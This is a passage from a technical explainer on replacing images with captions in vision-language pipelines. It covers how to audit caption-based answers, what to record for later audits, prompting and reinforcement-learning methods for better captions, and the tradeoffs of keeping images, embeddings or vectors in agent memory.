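If 300 checks find no errors, the error rate is therefore below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other large samples with no errors, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks. One error in 300 checks raises the limit to about 1.6%, and three errors raise it to about 2.6%.

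The arithmetic assumes that the checker catches every error. In the 2018 study by Bucher and colleagues, checkers caught only 36% of invented labels. If they caught all errors at that rate, finding none in 300 answers would show only that the true error rate is below about 2.8%. The answers should also come from different images, since a single bad caption can spoil many answers.

A random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter most. If 2% of answers concern open valves, a sample of 300 will include about six, and even if all six are correct, the error rate for open valves could still be as high as 39%. A builder who cares about open valves should sample photographs of them separately, including those for which the system answered "closed".

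### An invented log of 1,000 answers

Suppose a system has answered 1,000 questions about photographs of shelves. The captions support 700 of the answers and contradict 30, and the other 270 are guesses. The builder doesn't know this breakdown, or that 190 of the answers are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 40 repeat false statements from the captions, 30 contradict true statements in them, and 120 are guesses.

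For 80 answers, the reader model gives no quotation or quotes words that are not in the caption, so the builder marks these answers as guesses. Of the remaining 920, the judge marks 610 as entailed by the quotation, 110 as entailed by other words in the caption, 30 as contradicted and 170 as guesses. The captions actually support 30 of those 170 answers, and 50 of the 720 that the judge accepted as entailed are actually guesses.

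The builder then deletes the supporting words from those 720 captions. The answer stays the same in 165 cases, and in 95 of those it stays the same even with no caption. A person reads the 95 captions and finds that 25 don't settle the question, which leaves 695 of the 720 answers marked as supported. If unchanged answers were as common as in the tests by Lei and Liu, the deletion would flag at least 450 answers instead of 165.

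Next, the builder tests paired photographs of open and closed jars. The captions often give the wrong state, so the builder sets aside all 60 accepted answers about lids to be checked against the images. Fifteen of the answers repeat false captions.

| After this check | Answers still accepted | Wrong answers among them | Wrong because the caption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 190 | 40 |
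| finding the quotation | 920 | 155 | 40 |
| entailment | 720 | 63 | 40 |
| deletion and no caption | 695 | 52 | 40 |
| paired images | 635 | 37 | 25 |

The text checks remove 138 of the 190 wrong answers but none of the 40 that repeat false captions. Suppose a caption says "six jars" when the photograph shows five. The reader model answers "six" and quotes "six jars", which entails the answer. When the builder deletes those words, or the whole caption, the model declines to answer. A correct answer about a shelf with six jars would produce the same results at every step, so no check that uses only the text can distinguish the two answers.

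Finally, the builder compares 300 of the 635 remaining answers with the images and finds 17 errors, or 5.7%. The error rate for similar answers will probably be between about 4% and 9%. Of the 275 answers marked as guesses, 167 are right. The system can label all 275 as guesses or answer those questions from the images.

### What to record

An audit months later is possible only if the system has kept the right material. For each answer, along with the question, it should record:

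- **the image**, in the form and at the resolution the captioner received, because without it nobody can detect a false caption statement;
- **the caption**, exactly as the reader model received it, because running the captioner again may produce different text;
- **the captioner's prompt and version**, which show whether anyone asked for the missing fact and which other captions may have the same fault;
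- **the quoted words**, which show the auditor which part of the caption to compare with the image.

The record should also include the reader model's prompt and version, because changing either can alter how often the model guesses. If an audit shows that one version of the captioner confuses open and closed valves, the builder can use the record to find every answer that relied on that version's captions of valves and recheck the images.

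## Getting more of the image into the caption

If an audit shows that captions often omit a fact the application needs, the easiest remedy is to change the captioner's prompt. Training a better captioner takes more work. A builder can also give the captioner the user's question, but then the image has to stay available, and the resulting text may no longer be a description.

### Longer captions

CaptionQA compares four prompts. Switching from a prompt for a very short caption to "Describe this image in detail" adds roughly 300 words and raises accuracy by 33.8 points, averaged over the question categories. Asking for a very long caption adds about 150 more words but raises accuracy by only about another 0.4 points.

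The table gives the overall scores of six captioners under all four prompts. The last column gives the scores for a prompt that lists the categories of information the caption should include.

| Captioner | Very short | Default | Very long | List of categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 60.9 | 84.3 | 85.8 | 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.9 | 81.2 | 81.4 | 74.9 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 54.3 | 79.6 | 80.1 | 65.3 |
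| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 81.0 | 80.2 |
| NVLM-D-72B | 48.7 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 47.1 | 66.0 | 68.8 | 62.9 |

The average gain from very long captions is small, but the effect varies by captioner and type of image. LLaVA-OneVision gained 2.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 2.0, while NVLM-D lost 0.7. GPT-5 gained about 1.5 points on both natural images and shopping pages, but its score on embodied AI fell from 86.8 to 82.8. A builder should therefore try both prompts with the application's own captioner and images.

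Word count is also a poor measure of a caption's content. Jain and colleagues trained a captioner, and its average caption fell from 348 words to 115. A reader model answered 60% of the researchers' questions correctly whether it used the captions from before or after training.

### Listing the wanted details

CaptionQA's fourth prompt lists the kinds of information its questions cover, in the form "Attribute -> Color". This lowered accuracy by 10.8 points on average compared with the very long captions. The largest drop, 33.1 points, was in a category of document-specific questions. The only two gains were 0.4 and 2.0 points.

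Yang and colleagues think captioners copy the list's format and fill it in like a form. The paper's example is a GPT-5 caption that mentions the required topics but gives much less information than GPT-5's long caption.

This explanation is plausible, but the list isn't the only difference between the two prompts. The very long prompt includes the words "a very long and detailed caption", while the list prompt has no wording about length or detail. Some of the loss may come from that difference.

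The loss also depends heavily on the type of image. For the eight captioners whose scores the paper prints under both prompts, the average drop was 11.4 points on documents, 6.7 on shopping pages, 4.2 on natural images and 3.0 on embodied AI. List length does not explain the pattern, because the document list was the shortest, with 15 subcategories, and the natural image list was the longest, with 22. Perhaps a captioner transcribes the page when given a plain request but writes only "yes" under a heading about whether a table has column headers.

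Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to the list. Its score was 0.8 points lower than with the very long prompt and 1.2 points higher than with the default. InternVL3.5 lost about 15 points compared with the very long prompt. If form-filling is the cause, Claude's captions should contain full descriptions under the headings, and InternVL3.5's should contain only brief entries. Reading a few dozen captions from each would be a cheap first check. Other tests could separate the possible causes:

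- Keep the list and add the request for a very long and detailed caption. If accuracy recovers, the original wording caused much of the loss.
- Put the same topics in an ordinary sentence. If captioners were copying the format, this should do less harm.
- Limit the captions from both prompts to the same number of words. If the difference disappears, the list did harm mainly by making captions shorter.
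- Compare the cannot-answer rates. Brief entries should lead the reader model to decline more questions, while false entries should lead to more wrong answers.

A short list can work well, as it did when Weng and colleagues asked for only two facts about each object. A builder who needs six particular facts can request them separately, after the ordinary description, and add the answer to it. This requires another call to the captioner but removes nothing from the description.

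### Rewarding captions that answer questions

Instead of training a captioner to imitate reference captions, Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *CapRL*, trained one on how useful its captions were to a language model. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The method has six steps:

1. A large VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, writes multiple-choice questions about photographs, charts and documents.
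2. A small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tries each question with and without the image. The question stays only if the model is right with the image and wrong without it. About 75,000 images remain after this filter.
3. The captioner, which starts as another copy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, writes several captions of each image without seeing the questions.
4. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, answers questions from each caption, with the options in random order.
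5. Each caption receives a reward equal to the share of correct answers.
6. Training makes captions with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

If the text-only model answers N sampled questions from caption c, the reward is

R(c) = (number of correct answers) / N.

The training then compares captions of the same image. Suppose four captions of the shelf earn rewards of 0.25, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.75. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is about 0.18. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. The captioner becomes more likely to write captions like the highest-scoring one, which might mention that there are five jars and that one is open. If all four earn the same reward, the comparison favors none of them. A further penalty keeps the captioner from drifting too far from the original model.

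Apart from lucky guesses, the filter in step two keeps only questions that the untrained captioner could already answer from the image. The training should therefore do much more to make captions include details the captioner already recognizes than to help it recognize details it misses.

Xing and colleagues tested the trained captioner by having a language model answer questions from its captions alone. The table compares the trained captioner with the original model and the much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

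| Test | Original 3B captioner | After CapRL | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoVQA (infographics) | 40.2 | 64.8 | 60.8 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 65.6 | 80.5 | 80.2 |
| MMStar (general questions) | 46.4 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| SEED (general questions) | 64.1 | 70.6 | 69.3 |
| MMMU (college subjects) | 35.1 | 38.1 | 39.4 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 22.6 | 23.4 | 24.5 |
| Average of all 11 tests | 39.9 | 48.3 | 48.3 |

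The small captioner caught up with one that has 24 times as many parameters. Its largest gains were on infographics and charts, where it can copy words and numbers into the caption. On MMMU and MathVision, the small reader model may be unable to solve many of the problems however good the caption is.

This test probably favours the trained captioner, because its reader model was a fine-tuned version of the model that gave the rewards. The captioner may have learned to write captions that suit that model in particular. When Tang and colleagues tested the same captioner on a different mix of nine benchmarks, it beat the original model by 5.3 points, compared with 8.4 in the first test.

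One question per training image is enough for most of the improvement. With 20,000 training images, the average score on five of the tests rose from 40.6 to 48.0 with one question per image and to 48.5 with three. Training only on charts and documents also improved results on other kinds of images. The captioner seems to learn to include more detail in general, which helps a builder who can't write questions about every fact that may matter.

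Rewarding captions with a judge model's overall rating worked much worse. One judge favored short captions, and the captioner eventually wrote nothing but ":description". Another favored long captions, and the captioner wrote passages unrelated to the image. The average scores with these judges were 38.4 and 42.5, respectively.

### Invented details

Tang and colleagues saw correctness fall when training rewarded captions only for letting questions be answered. In their tests of the finished models, an average of 66.9% of the CapRL captioner's claims passed a check against the image, compared with 67.8% for the model it started from. CapRL therefore did little harm to correctness on average, although the drop on one test, MME, was 3.2 points.

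CCCaption, their own method, adds a reward for correctness, based on a VLM's check of up to five claims per caption. The total reward is

R = αR_completeness + (1 − α)R_correctness,

with α set to 0.05, so correctness gets 95% of the weight. One reason for such a heavy weight may be that false claims are rare, which leaves little difference in correctness between captions of the same image.

Tang and colleagues also changed the questions. They had four VLMs write them, because questions from a single model may share its blind spots. They also trained more often on hard-to-predict questions than on those that every caption answered or every caption missed. The next table shows the results of training with each reward on two tests. "Answered" is the percentage of questions answered correctly from the captions, and "correct" is the score for claims that the image supports.

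| Rewards used in training | ChartQA answered | ChartQA correct | OCRBench answered | OCRBench correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 71.0 | 64.5 | 50.2 | 82.3 |
| completeness only | 74.6 | 65.8 | 47.9 | 81.9 |
| correctness only | 71.6 | 68.1 | 40.5 | 83.6 |
| both | 75.1 | 66.7 | 55.3 | 83.1 |

OCRBench tests reading text in images. Rewarding only correctness lowered the score by nearly ten points, presumably because a captioner can avoid mistakes by transcribing less. Rewarding only completeness also lowered the number of OCRBench questions answered, which is harder to explain. Differences of two or three points may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

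Across all the tests, CCCaption raised the share of questions answered from 50.1% to 52.8% and the correctness score only from 70.2 to 70.6. The finished captioner beat CapRL's by 1.7 points on questions answered, but it started from a newer model that was already within about a point of CapRL's captioner. It also started from the same VLM that checked the claims, so the VLM could have missed some of the captioner's errors.

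### Captions that grow too long

The other fault in rewarding answers is that an extra sentence may answer another question and seldom lowers the reward. Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026), a different group from CaptionQA's, found in *CapRL++* that captions kept growing during training. Without a limit, more than 30% became so long that the system cut them off.

CapRL++ adds a reward for staying within a length limit. Captions of up to 2,048 tokens earn the full length reward, which then falls linearly to zero at 3,072 tokens. In tests on video, the captions became shorter and remained about as useful to the reader model. But because 2,048 tokens is roughly 1,500 English words, the reward prevents extremely long captions without encouraging short ones.

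On images, the method improved coverage much more than factuality. In a separate test of detailed captions, training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's coverage score from 59.3 to 73.7 and its factuality score from 79.3 to 80.5. The 72-billion-parameter version scored lower than the trained 3B model on coverage, at 69.7, but higher on factuality, at 83.8.

The tradeoff was sharper on video. On CaReBench's object descriptions, recall rose from 29.9% to 54.8%, but precision fell from 80.3% to 70.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to correct details that the reference descriptions omit. Precision also fell on Dream-1K, another video test, from 89.4% to 82.3%. Omitted details are a weaker explanation there, because Gemini 3 Flash had rewritten the references to be denser and the scoring allowed for plausible extra details.

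Newer captioners also gain less from this training. On four image tests that CapRL++ reports for both models, the older 3-billion-parameter model gained about 7 points on average, and the newer Qwen3-VL-4B gained 2.4. Training the newer model on images and then on video raised its gain on the same tests to about 3.5 points. Newer models may already include more of what they can detect in their captions, so the reward has less to improve.

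### Training without questions

Jain and colleagues used no questions or reference captions to train their captioner, which writes much shorter captions. Their method, SimLoss, uses a separate image model to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, so that similar images get similar lists. The captioner's internal state is also converted into an embedding, and training pushes it to match the embedding of its own image better than those of the other images in the batch.

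For image i, let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between its embedding and the captioner's state for image j. The training reduces

−log [exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)],

where τ is a constant that controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The expression is small when image i matches its own state far better than the others. A state that represents only "a lamp on a table" would match many photographs, so this training favours states that retain what is particular to one of them.

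The training raised precision but not recall. CapMAS did almost as well as the trained captioner on the two measures combined, but it took 115 seconds per image, compared with 5.8.

The coverage results for CapRL++ suggest that small captioners can include more of the remaining facts, despite the flat recall. Coverage rose by 14.4 points on the same kind of measure, though on a different test. A reward for answered questions seems better at getting omitted facts into a caption, while SimLoss seems better at removing false statements and unnecessary words.

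### Giving the captioner the question

A captioner that knows the question is about jars can spend its words on their number and positions and ignore the wallpaper.

Qiao, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Prism*, measured the effect of adding a question-specific instruction to the captioning prompt. They first had VLMs describe images from a generic instruction. They then gave GPT-3.5 the text of each question and had it write an extra instruction about what to describe. The VLM received the image and both instructions, and GPT-3.5 answered the question from the resulting description. The table gives scores on MMStar overall and on its questions about fine-grained perception.

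| Captioner | Overall, generic | Overall, question-specific | Fine-grained, generic | Fine-grained, question-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4 | 54.5 | 41.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4V | 43.9 | 47.9 | 33.2 | 43.6 |
| InternVL-Chat-v1.5 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 33.2 | 42.4 |
| GeminiPro-V | 42.8 | 44.1 | 36.0 | 35.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (Vicuna-7B) | 39.3 | 40.3 | 28.8 | 37.6 |

All 15 captioners in the study improved overall, by 0.6 to 6.1 points. Scores on fine detail often rose more, as expected if a generic description leaves out much that the captioner can report when asked. GPT-4o gained 10.0 points on fine-grained perception but only 3.2 on coarse perception, which covers an image's general content.

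The extra instruction can also lower scores. LLaVA-NeXT gained on fine detail but lost 6.4 points on coarse perception. Qiao and colleagues suggest that some captioners have trouble understanding specific instructions in certain subjects. The category scores move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies about 250 questions per category, so a change of two or three points may be due to chance.

With GPT-4o as both captioner and reader, the system scored 61% on MMStar, compared with 61.6% when GPT-4o answered directly from the images. On these scores alone, the question-specific captions seem to have lost almost nothing.

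The 61% includes some lucky guesses, however. When the system gave no usable answer, often because the reader model declined, Qiao and colleagues picked an option at random. If that happened on 8% of questions with four options each, random picks would account for about two of the 61 points. The GPT-3.5 tests counted refusals as failures, so the rise from 54.5 to 61 does not come entirely from a better reader model.

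These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact gains are mostly of historical interest. The method also works if the captioner gets an instruction such as "count the jars and describe each lid" instead of the question itself. This specifies what to describe without revealing the answer options.

### Follow-up questions

If a question-aware caption still misses something, a reader model that notices the omission can ask for the missing detail, as DeepSeek-R1 could in *Be My Eyes*. Suppose the user asks whether the jars on the shelf will fit into a box with six compartments, and the first caption mentions "several jars" without giving a number. The reader model asks for a count, the captioner looks again and reports five, and the reader model then asks whether any jar is wider than the rest. The second question depends on the first answer, so it couldn't have been in the original prompt.

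Follow-up questions to the captioner only work if the reader model detects that the caption is insufficient. If it has already assumed there are five jars, it won't send a question about the number. A builder can use the quotation check to trigger the follow-up, so that when the reader model can't quote words that settle the question, the system goes back to the captioner before accepting any answer.

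As a follow-up question, "Is there any writing on the label, and if so, can you read it?" is safer than "What does the label say?", which implies that there is legible text.

All of this takes time. In tests by Jain and colleagues, an ordinary captioner with 7 billion parameters took 8.7 seconds per image. At that speed, 50 question-aware captions take over seven minutes, while a single question-blind caption can be reused for all 50 questions. Captions limited to the question may be shorter and faster to generate. But follow-ups have to run one after another, since each depends on the last answer, and the user waits for all of them.

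If people ask about only a few of the images, captioning on request takes less processing time overall. Captioning 10,000 stored photographs in advance would take about 24 hours on the same processor, while captioning only the 100 that users ask about would take about 15 minutes. But the system still has to find the right photograph, and without captions it needs some other index. It can keep a short question-blind caption of each photograph for searching, then write a question-aware one once a search finds the image.

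### Answers passed on as captions

A captioner that is given the question may answer it instead of describing the image. If the question is whether a shelf has enough jars for six people, the caption may be "there are not enough jars". The reader model repeats this, and the user gets the right answer if the captioner was right. But the caption doesn't include a jar count or show whether the captioner made one.

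With a multiple-choice question, a question-aware captioner could, in the extreme case, write only an answer, such as the letter B. If the captioner is as accurate as a VLM answering directly, the caption gap is zero, even though a choice among four options carries at most two bits of information and the caption contains nothing else about the image. A small gap with question-aware captions is therefore good evidence that the system answers those questions well, but not that its captions describe the images well.

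The text checks don't reveal the problem. The reader model can quote "there are not enough jars", which entails its answer, and the answer will probably change if the builder deletes those words. A human reader of the caption learns only that one model's output agrees with another's.

Passing on answers also removes a main reason for using a separate reader model. In tests by Qiao and colleagues, most small VLMs did better when they described the image and GPT-3.5 answered than when they answered alone. GPT-3.5 was better at reasoning from the description. If the small VLM sends its own conclusion, GPT-3.5 may adopt it, including any mistake in arithmetic or logic.

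The RAPID system openly gives the reader model tentative solutions. A labelled solution is less misleading than one presented as part of a description, because someone checking the log can tell it is a conclusion. The builder can store the solution in a separate field and require the reader model to quote evidence only from the description.

A builder can test how much a system relies on answers passed on in captions by having a judge remove every sentence that directly answers the question but reports nothing visible. The judge would remove "there are not enough jars" but keep "five jars stand on the shelf", even if the question was how many jars there are. If accuracy falls sharply when the reader model works from the remaining text, the captions were mostly supplying conclusions.

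Another way to test a caption is to ask a second question about the same fact. "Five jars stand on the shelf" answers whether there are enough jars for six people and whether there are enough for four, while "there are not enough jars for six people" answers only the first. A builder could write two or three questions for each important fact, show the captioner only one, and have the reader model answer the others from the caption.

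The same precaution matters in training. CapRL's captioner cannot pass on answers to particular questions, because it writes each caption before the reader model receives the questions. If the captioner were given the questions and the reward stayed the same, a caption containing only the correct option would earn the full reward.

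## Deciding when to keep the image

Better prompts and training reduce what captions lose, but a builder still has to decide whether the model that answers should get the image. The evidence is mixed. In 2021, Salaberria and colleagues got slightly better results from captions than from image features on questions that need outside knowledge. GPT-4o later scored almost as well from question-specific captions as from images. In CaptionQA, however, scores were 5 to 42 points lower with captions than with images, depending on the captioner and the kind of image.

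The decision is hardest for agents that store what they see, because they have to choose what to keep long before anyone asks about it.

### Images and captions in an agent's memory

*Read Before You Use* compares the two kinds of memory using WorldMemArena, a benchmark of questions about what an agent saw and did earlier. The material includes computer screens, games, simulated homes and records of people's daily lives. For each question, the memory system AUGUSTUS retrieved stored images and text, and the small VLM Qwen3-VL-4B used them to answer.

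The researchers wanted to exclude failures caused by missing memories. They began with 580 questions and dropped 45 that a model answered correctly without any memory. The language model GPT-6-Luna then judged whether each retrieved memory contained every fact needed for the right answer. It read the benchmark's reference captions instead of the images and accepted 245 of the 535 memories.

Qwen3-VL-4B then answered the 245 questions several times. The stored text stayed the same, and only the form of the images changed.

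| Form of the stored images | Memories still sufficient (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| original images | not judged | 53.9 |
| reference captions | 100.0 | 75.6 |
| captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | 67.3 | 48.6 |
| captions by GPT-4o-mini | 60.8 | 46.9 |
| images and captions by Qwen3-VL-4B | not judged | 52.1 |

The same model answers in every row, so unlike CaptionQA's gaps, these differences don't include the effect of changing the answering model. Replacing the images with generated captions lowered the scores by 5.3 and 7.0 points, or only about 13 and 17 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Giving the model both the images and the captions did not help.

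The middle column shows a larger loss. When GPT-6-Luna judged the memories again with the generated captions, about a third or more no longer contained everything the answer needed. This includes a few cases where the judge returned no usable verdict, but excluding them raises the two figures only to 69.9% and 61.8%.

The missing facts were often small. One question asked what appeared next to the mouse cursor in a screenshot. The answer was a loading spinner, which GPT-4o-mini left out and Qwen3-VL-4B described as a gear icon. Another question depended on crossed-out dates in the corner of a whiteboard. GPT-4o-mini didn't mention them, while Qwen3-VL-4B transcribed the dates but left out that they were crossed out. In a Minecraft scene, neither captioner identified the seeds in the player's hand.

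These losses are enough to explain why the generated captions did so much worse than the reference captions. Suppose the model correctly answered 75.6% of the questions whose memories were still sufficient, and none of the others. It would score 50.9% with Qwen3-VL-4B's captions and 46.0% with GPT-4o-mini's, close to the actual 48.6% and 46.9%. The model probably guessed some answers correctly when the memories were insufficient, and scored a little below 75.6% when they were sufficient.

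Both captioners are fairly weak by current standards, and the prompt asked for only three to six sentences. A stronger captioner writing several hundred words would probably keep more of these facts.

### Why the reference captions did so well

The reference captions beat the images by 21.7 points, but the test favored the captions. The researchers had kept only the memories whose reference captions contained the answer, and nobody checked that the images showed it clearly. This selection removed 290 memories, including any where the image would have had the advantage because it showed a fact that the reference caption left out. The result therefore doesn't establish that a good enough captioner makes the images unnecessary.

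The reference captions also match the questions suspiciously well. The spinner question and its reference caption both place the cursor "near the upper-center of the screen". The whiteboard question is about what shows that a plan was still unsettled. Its reference caption mentions crossed-out resignation dates and adds that they reveal "a real reframing moment", which is an interpretation of the photograph and most of the answer. The questions and captions probably came from the same notes, or one set was based on the other.

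A captioner in a working system has no such help. It has to describe a desktop with dozens of icons without knowing that someone will later ask about the cursor. The 75.6% is better read as the score this model can reach when the text contains every fact it needs, which still leaves about a quarter of the questions answered wrong.

### What the model missed in the images

Even with the images, Qwen3-VL-4B got nearly half of the questions wrong. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-6-Luna write *read probes*, short questions that each test one fact needed for the answer. They ran the probes with AUGUSTUS, two other memory systems and a set of memories that people had selected.

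In about 21% of cases, the model got at least one probe and the original question wrong. In another 29% to 32%, it passed every probe but still got the original question wrong. The second group may include some partial misreadings, because the researchers graded probes about images more leniently than probes about text.

On a larger test set, the untrained model answered 94.1% of the probes about text correctly but only 60.9% of those about images. This helps explain why captions lowered the score by only five to seven points. They lost many facts, but the model often failed to read those facts from the images anyway. If a VLM read images better, its score would drop more with captions, unless it also wrote better captions.

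The researchers then trained the VLM in two stages to use its images better. They first taught it to answer probes from the images, using correct answers it had given from the reference captions. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering the original questions. The table gives accuracy on 2,073 test questions, averaged over the three memory systems.

| Model | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
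|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.7 | 58.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.4 | not trained |
| GPT-5-mini | 62.4 | not trained |

The trained 8-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed the untrained 32-billion-parameter one. A builder who keeps the images can benefit from this kind of improvement later, but even a better VLM can't recover a spinner from a stored caption that left it out.

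### Puzzles that became easier with text

Text can help when the captioner knows what matters in a picture. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that VLMs fail at abstract visual puzzles mainly because they misperceive the pictures. The paper uses three sets of puzzles. In Mini-ARC, the model sees pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In Bongard-LOGO, the model decides which of two groups a drawing belongs to, and in ACRE it decides which objects activate a board.

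A VLM first described each picture separately, so that the descriptions could not reveal a pattern across pictures. A second model, or another copy of the same one, then used the descriptions to solve the puzzle.

| Puzzles | Describing model | Solving model | Solved without descriptions (%) | Solved with descriptions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 8.1 | 20.1 |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 62.0 | 73.0 |
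| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 34.5 |
| ACRE | GPT-4o | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0 | 82.5 |

Descriptions by the same model added 11 to 12.5 points. Descriptions by GPT-4o helped the much weaker LLaVA-1.5 far more, but GPT-4o did even better working alone from the pictures, solving 93.0% of the ACRE puzzles.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 50 Mini-ARC puzzles. With the descriptions, failures due to misperception fell from 39 to 24, while failures due to reasoning rose from 5 to 13. They classified each failure by its earliest mistake, so correcting a misperception could expose a reasoning error that would have occurred anyway.

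In the paper's formula for the second stage, the solving model receives each picture together with its description. These results therefore show that a description can help a model that also has the image, but not that the description could replace the image.

The puzzles also suit captions unusually well because they contain a few plain shapes, and the prompts asked the describing model for features such as objects, colours and shapes. In the agent-memory study, adding a general-purpose caption to the images did not improve results, probably because the captioner had no such guidance. The puzzle-solving models date from 2023 and 2024, so current models may gain less from captions.

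### What direct image access loses

A VLM doesn't use every detail of an image either. Its *vision encoder* turns small patches of the image into embeddings. In many VLMs, a small network called a *connector* then converts these into a form the language part can process. In *Lost in Embeddings*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied what the connector loses in three open VLMs: LLaVA, Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL.

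The first test compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar embeddings, before and after the connector. Only about half of these neighbours stayed the same in LLaVA and Idefics2, and about a tenth did in Qwen2.5-VL.

However, a change of neighbours isn't necessarily a loss. When Li and colleagues used the embeddings to search for similar photographs of birds, the connector lowered the score for the top five results from 21.8 to 17.2 in LLaVA and from 30.8 to 25.3 in Idefics2. But in Qwen2.5-VL, whose neighbours had changed the most, the score rose from 11.7 to 26.4. The connector can make information about the bird easier to search, even though it can't add any.

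They then trained another network to reconstruct the encoder's embeddings from the connector's output, patch by patch. On photographs taken by blind and low-vision people, LLaVA and Idefics2 tended to answer less accurately when the patches containing the answer were hard to reconstruct. In one example, LLaVA was asked for the fifth number and answered 18 instead of 8. Patches showing the 8 were among the ten worst reconstructed in the image. Qwen2.5-VL showed no clear link between reconstruction and accuracy.

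The reconstruction test can overstate the loss, because the new network may not have learned to recover information that was still there. The agent-memory study gives some support for this. Its training left the vision encoder and connector unchanged, yet the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on image probes rose from 60.9% to 69.8%. Some of the facts the model had missed must therefore have already been reaching its language part.

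None of this favours captions over images when the same VLM would handle both. The image goes through the same encoder and connector either way, so the caption lacks anything they lose, plus whatever the VLM leaves out when writing it. A caption can still be better if the captioner extracts much more from the image than the VLM that would otherwise answer, as GPT-4o did compared with LLaVA-1.5.

### Searching by image embeddings

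A system that keeps its images must be able to find the right one later. It can search for them without captions by storing an embedding of each image. *RAVEN*, a robot memory, stores each embedding with the image, the time and the robot's position. When someone asks a question, a VLM searches this memory by description, time or place. It receives the matching images and can search again before it answers.

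The table compares RAVEN with ReMEmbR, which stores and searches captions, and with a VLM given the images directly, or a subset if they don't all fit. The VLM is Gemini 2.5 Flash in the FindingDory rows and Gemini 3 Pro in the others.

| Test | Captions (%) | RAVEN (%) | Images without search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot, 21 questions | 80.5 | 90.0 | 86.2 |
| Simulated homes, 157 questions | 61.4 | 86.6 | 88.8 |
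| FindingDory, all recordings | 27.2 | 35.1 | 38.2 |
| FindingDory, longest recordings | 25.0 | 32.2 | 28.2 |
| NaVQA, outdoor robot recordings | 66.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 |

RAVEN scores higher than the captions in every row, but poor search explains part of the difference. In these tests, ReMEmbR searched its captions with an embedding model designed for both images and text. With one designed for text, its NaVQA score rose to 74.3%, almost equal to RAVEN's. The same change barely affected its FindingDory score (27.3% against 27.2%), so better text search doesn't always close the gap.

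RAVEN's advantage over captions was larger for hard questions. With Gemini 3 Pro, RAVEN scored 11 points higher than GPT-4o-mini captions on simple questions about tour videos and 24 points higher on hard questions. The hard questions were about different recordings, and some concerned small objects and text.

RAVEN saves the most work on long recordings. On the longest recordings in FindingDory, which average about 3,000 images, it retrieved 7.4% of the memory per question and scored higher than the VLM without search. It also kept about 90% of its performance when it stored only one image about every eight seconds.

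RAVEN needs a capable vision-language model. With Qwen3-VL-32B, it scored 30.0% on the real-robot questions, while returning the image whose embedding best matched the question scored 66.7%.

A person can't read the embeddings, so it's hard to tell why a search missed a photograph. But they can read the words the VLM searched for and open the images it retrieved. It's harder to tell what the VLM took from those images, as it is whenever a model accesses images directly.

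### Passing vectors instead of words

*Latent-Lens* passes vectors between the models instead of text. A small VLM processes the image and the question, and the system averages activations from its early, middle and late layers into three vectors. A small trained network then converts these into a form that a text-only language model can use. The language model receives the vectors before the words of the question and is lightly trained to use them.

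The table gives accuracy on CLEVR, which has computer-generated scenes of simple solids, and on GQA, which has photographs. The language model received similar light training in every row.

| What the language model received besides the question | CLEVR (%) | GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 42.4 | 46.2 |
| a short answer from the VLM | 58.3 | 61.8 |
| one or two sentences of visual evidence | 69.5 | 58.2 |
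| vectors | 81.0 | 65.4 |

The study mainly compares the vectors with the short answers, which averaged about one word and so are a poor substitute for a caption. Sentences of evidence reduced the difference on CLEVR from about 23 points to 11.5. Results with the vectors also varied across three training runs, with standard deviations of 7.9 points on CLEVR and 5.4 on GQA, so their lead on GQA is uncertain.

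Both models are very small (256 million and 500 million parameters), and larger ones might lose less when they communicate in words. The speed advantage of vectors is clearer, since an answer took 0.78 seconds with them and 2.14 seconds when the VLM first wrote a 50-token description.

The vectors are the worst of these alternatives for anyone who has to check the answers. The paper acknowledges that they are harder to inspect and audit than text. Nobody can quote the part that supports an answer, or delete a phrase and ask again, as they could with text.

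The vectors may also encode an answer more than a description of the image. On CLEVR, a simple classifier predicted the right answer from the late-layer activations 70.1% of the time, while the VLM's written answers were right 58.6% of the time. A question-aware caption that contains only a conclusion has the same fault, but a person can spot it by reading the caption.

The system is also less flexible than one that passes text. The builder needs access to the internals of both models, which paid services rarely offer, and each new pair needs its own training. The image still has to be available when someone asks the question, because the VLM processes the two together.

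### Keeping a link to the image

A simpler compromise is to store a caption with a link to the original image. The reader model uses the caption if it contains enough information to answer the question. Otherwise, the system passes the image and the question to a VLM. RAVEN comes closest to testing this arrangement, since its VLM also looks at stored images on request, but it finds them through embeddings rather than captions.

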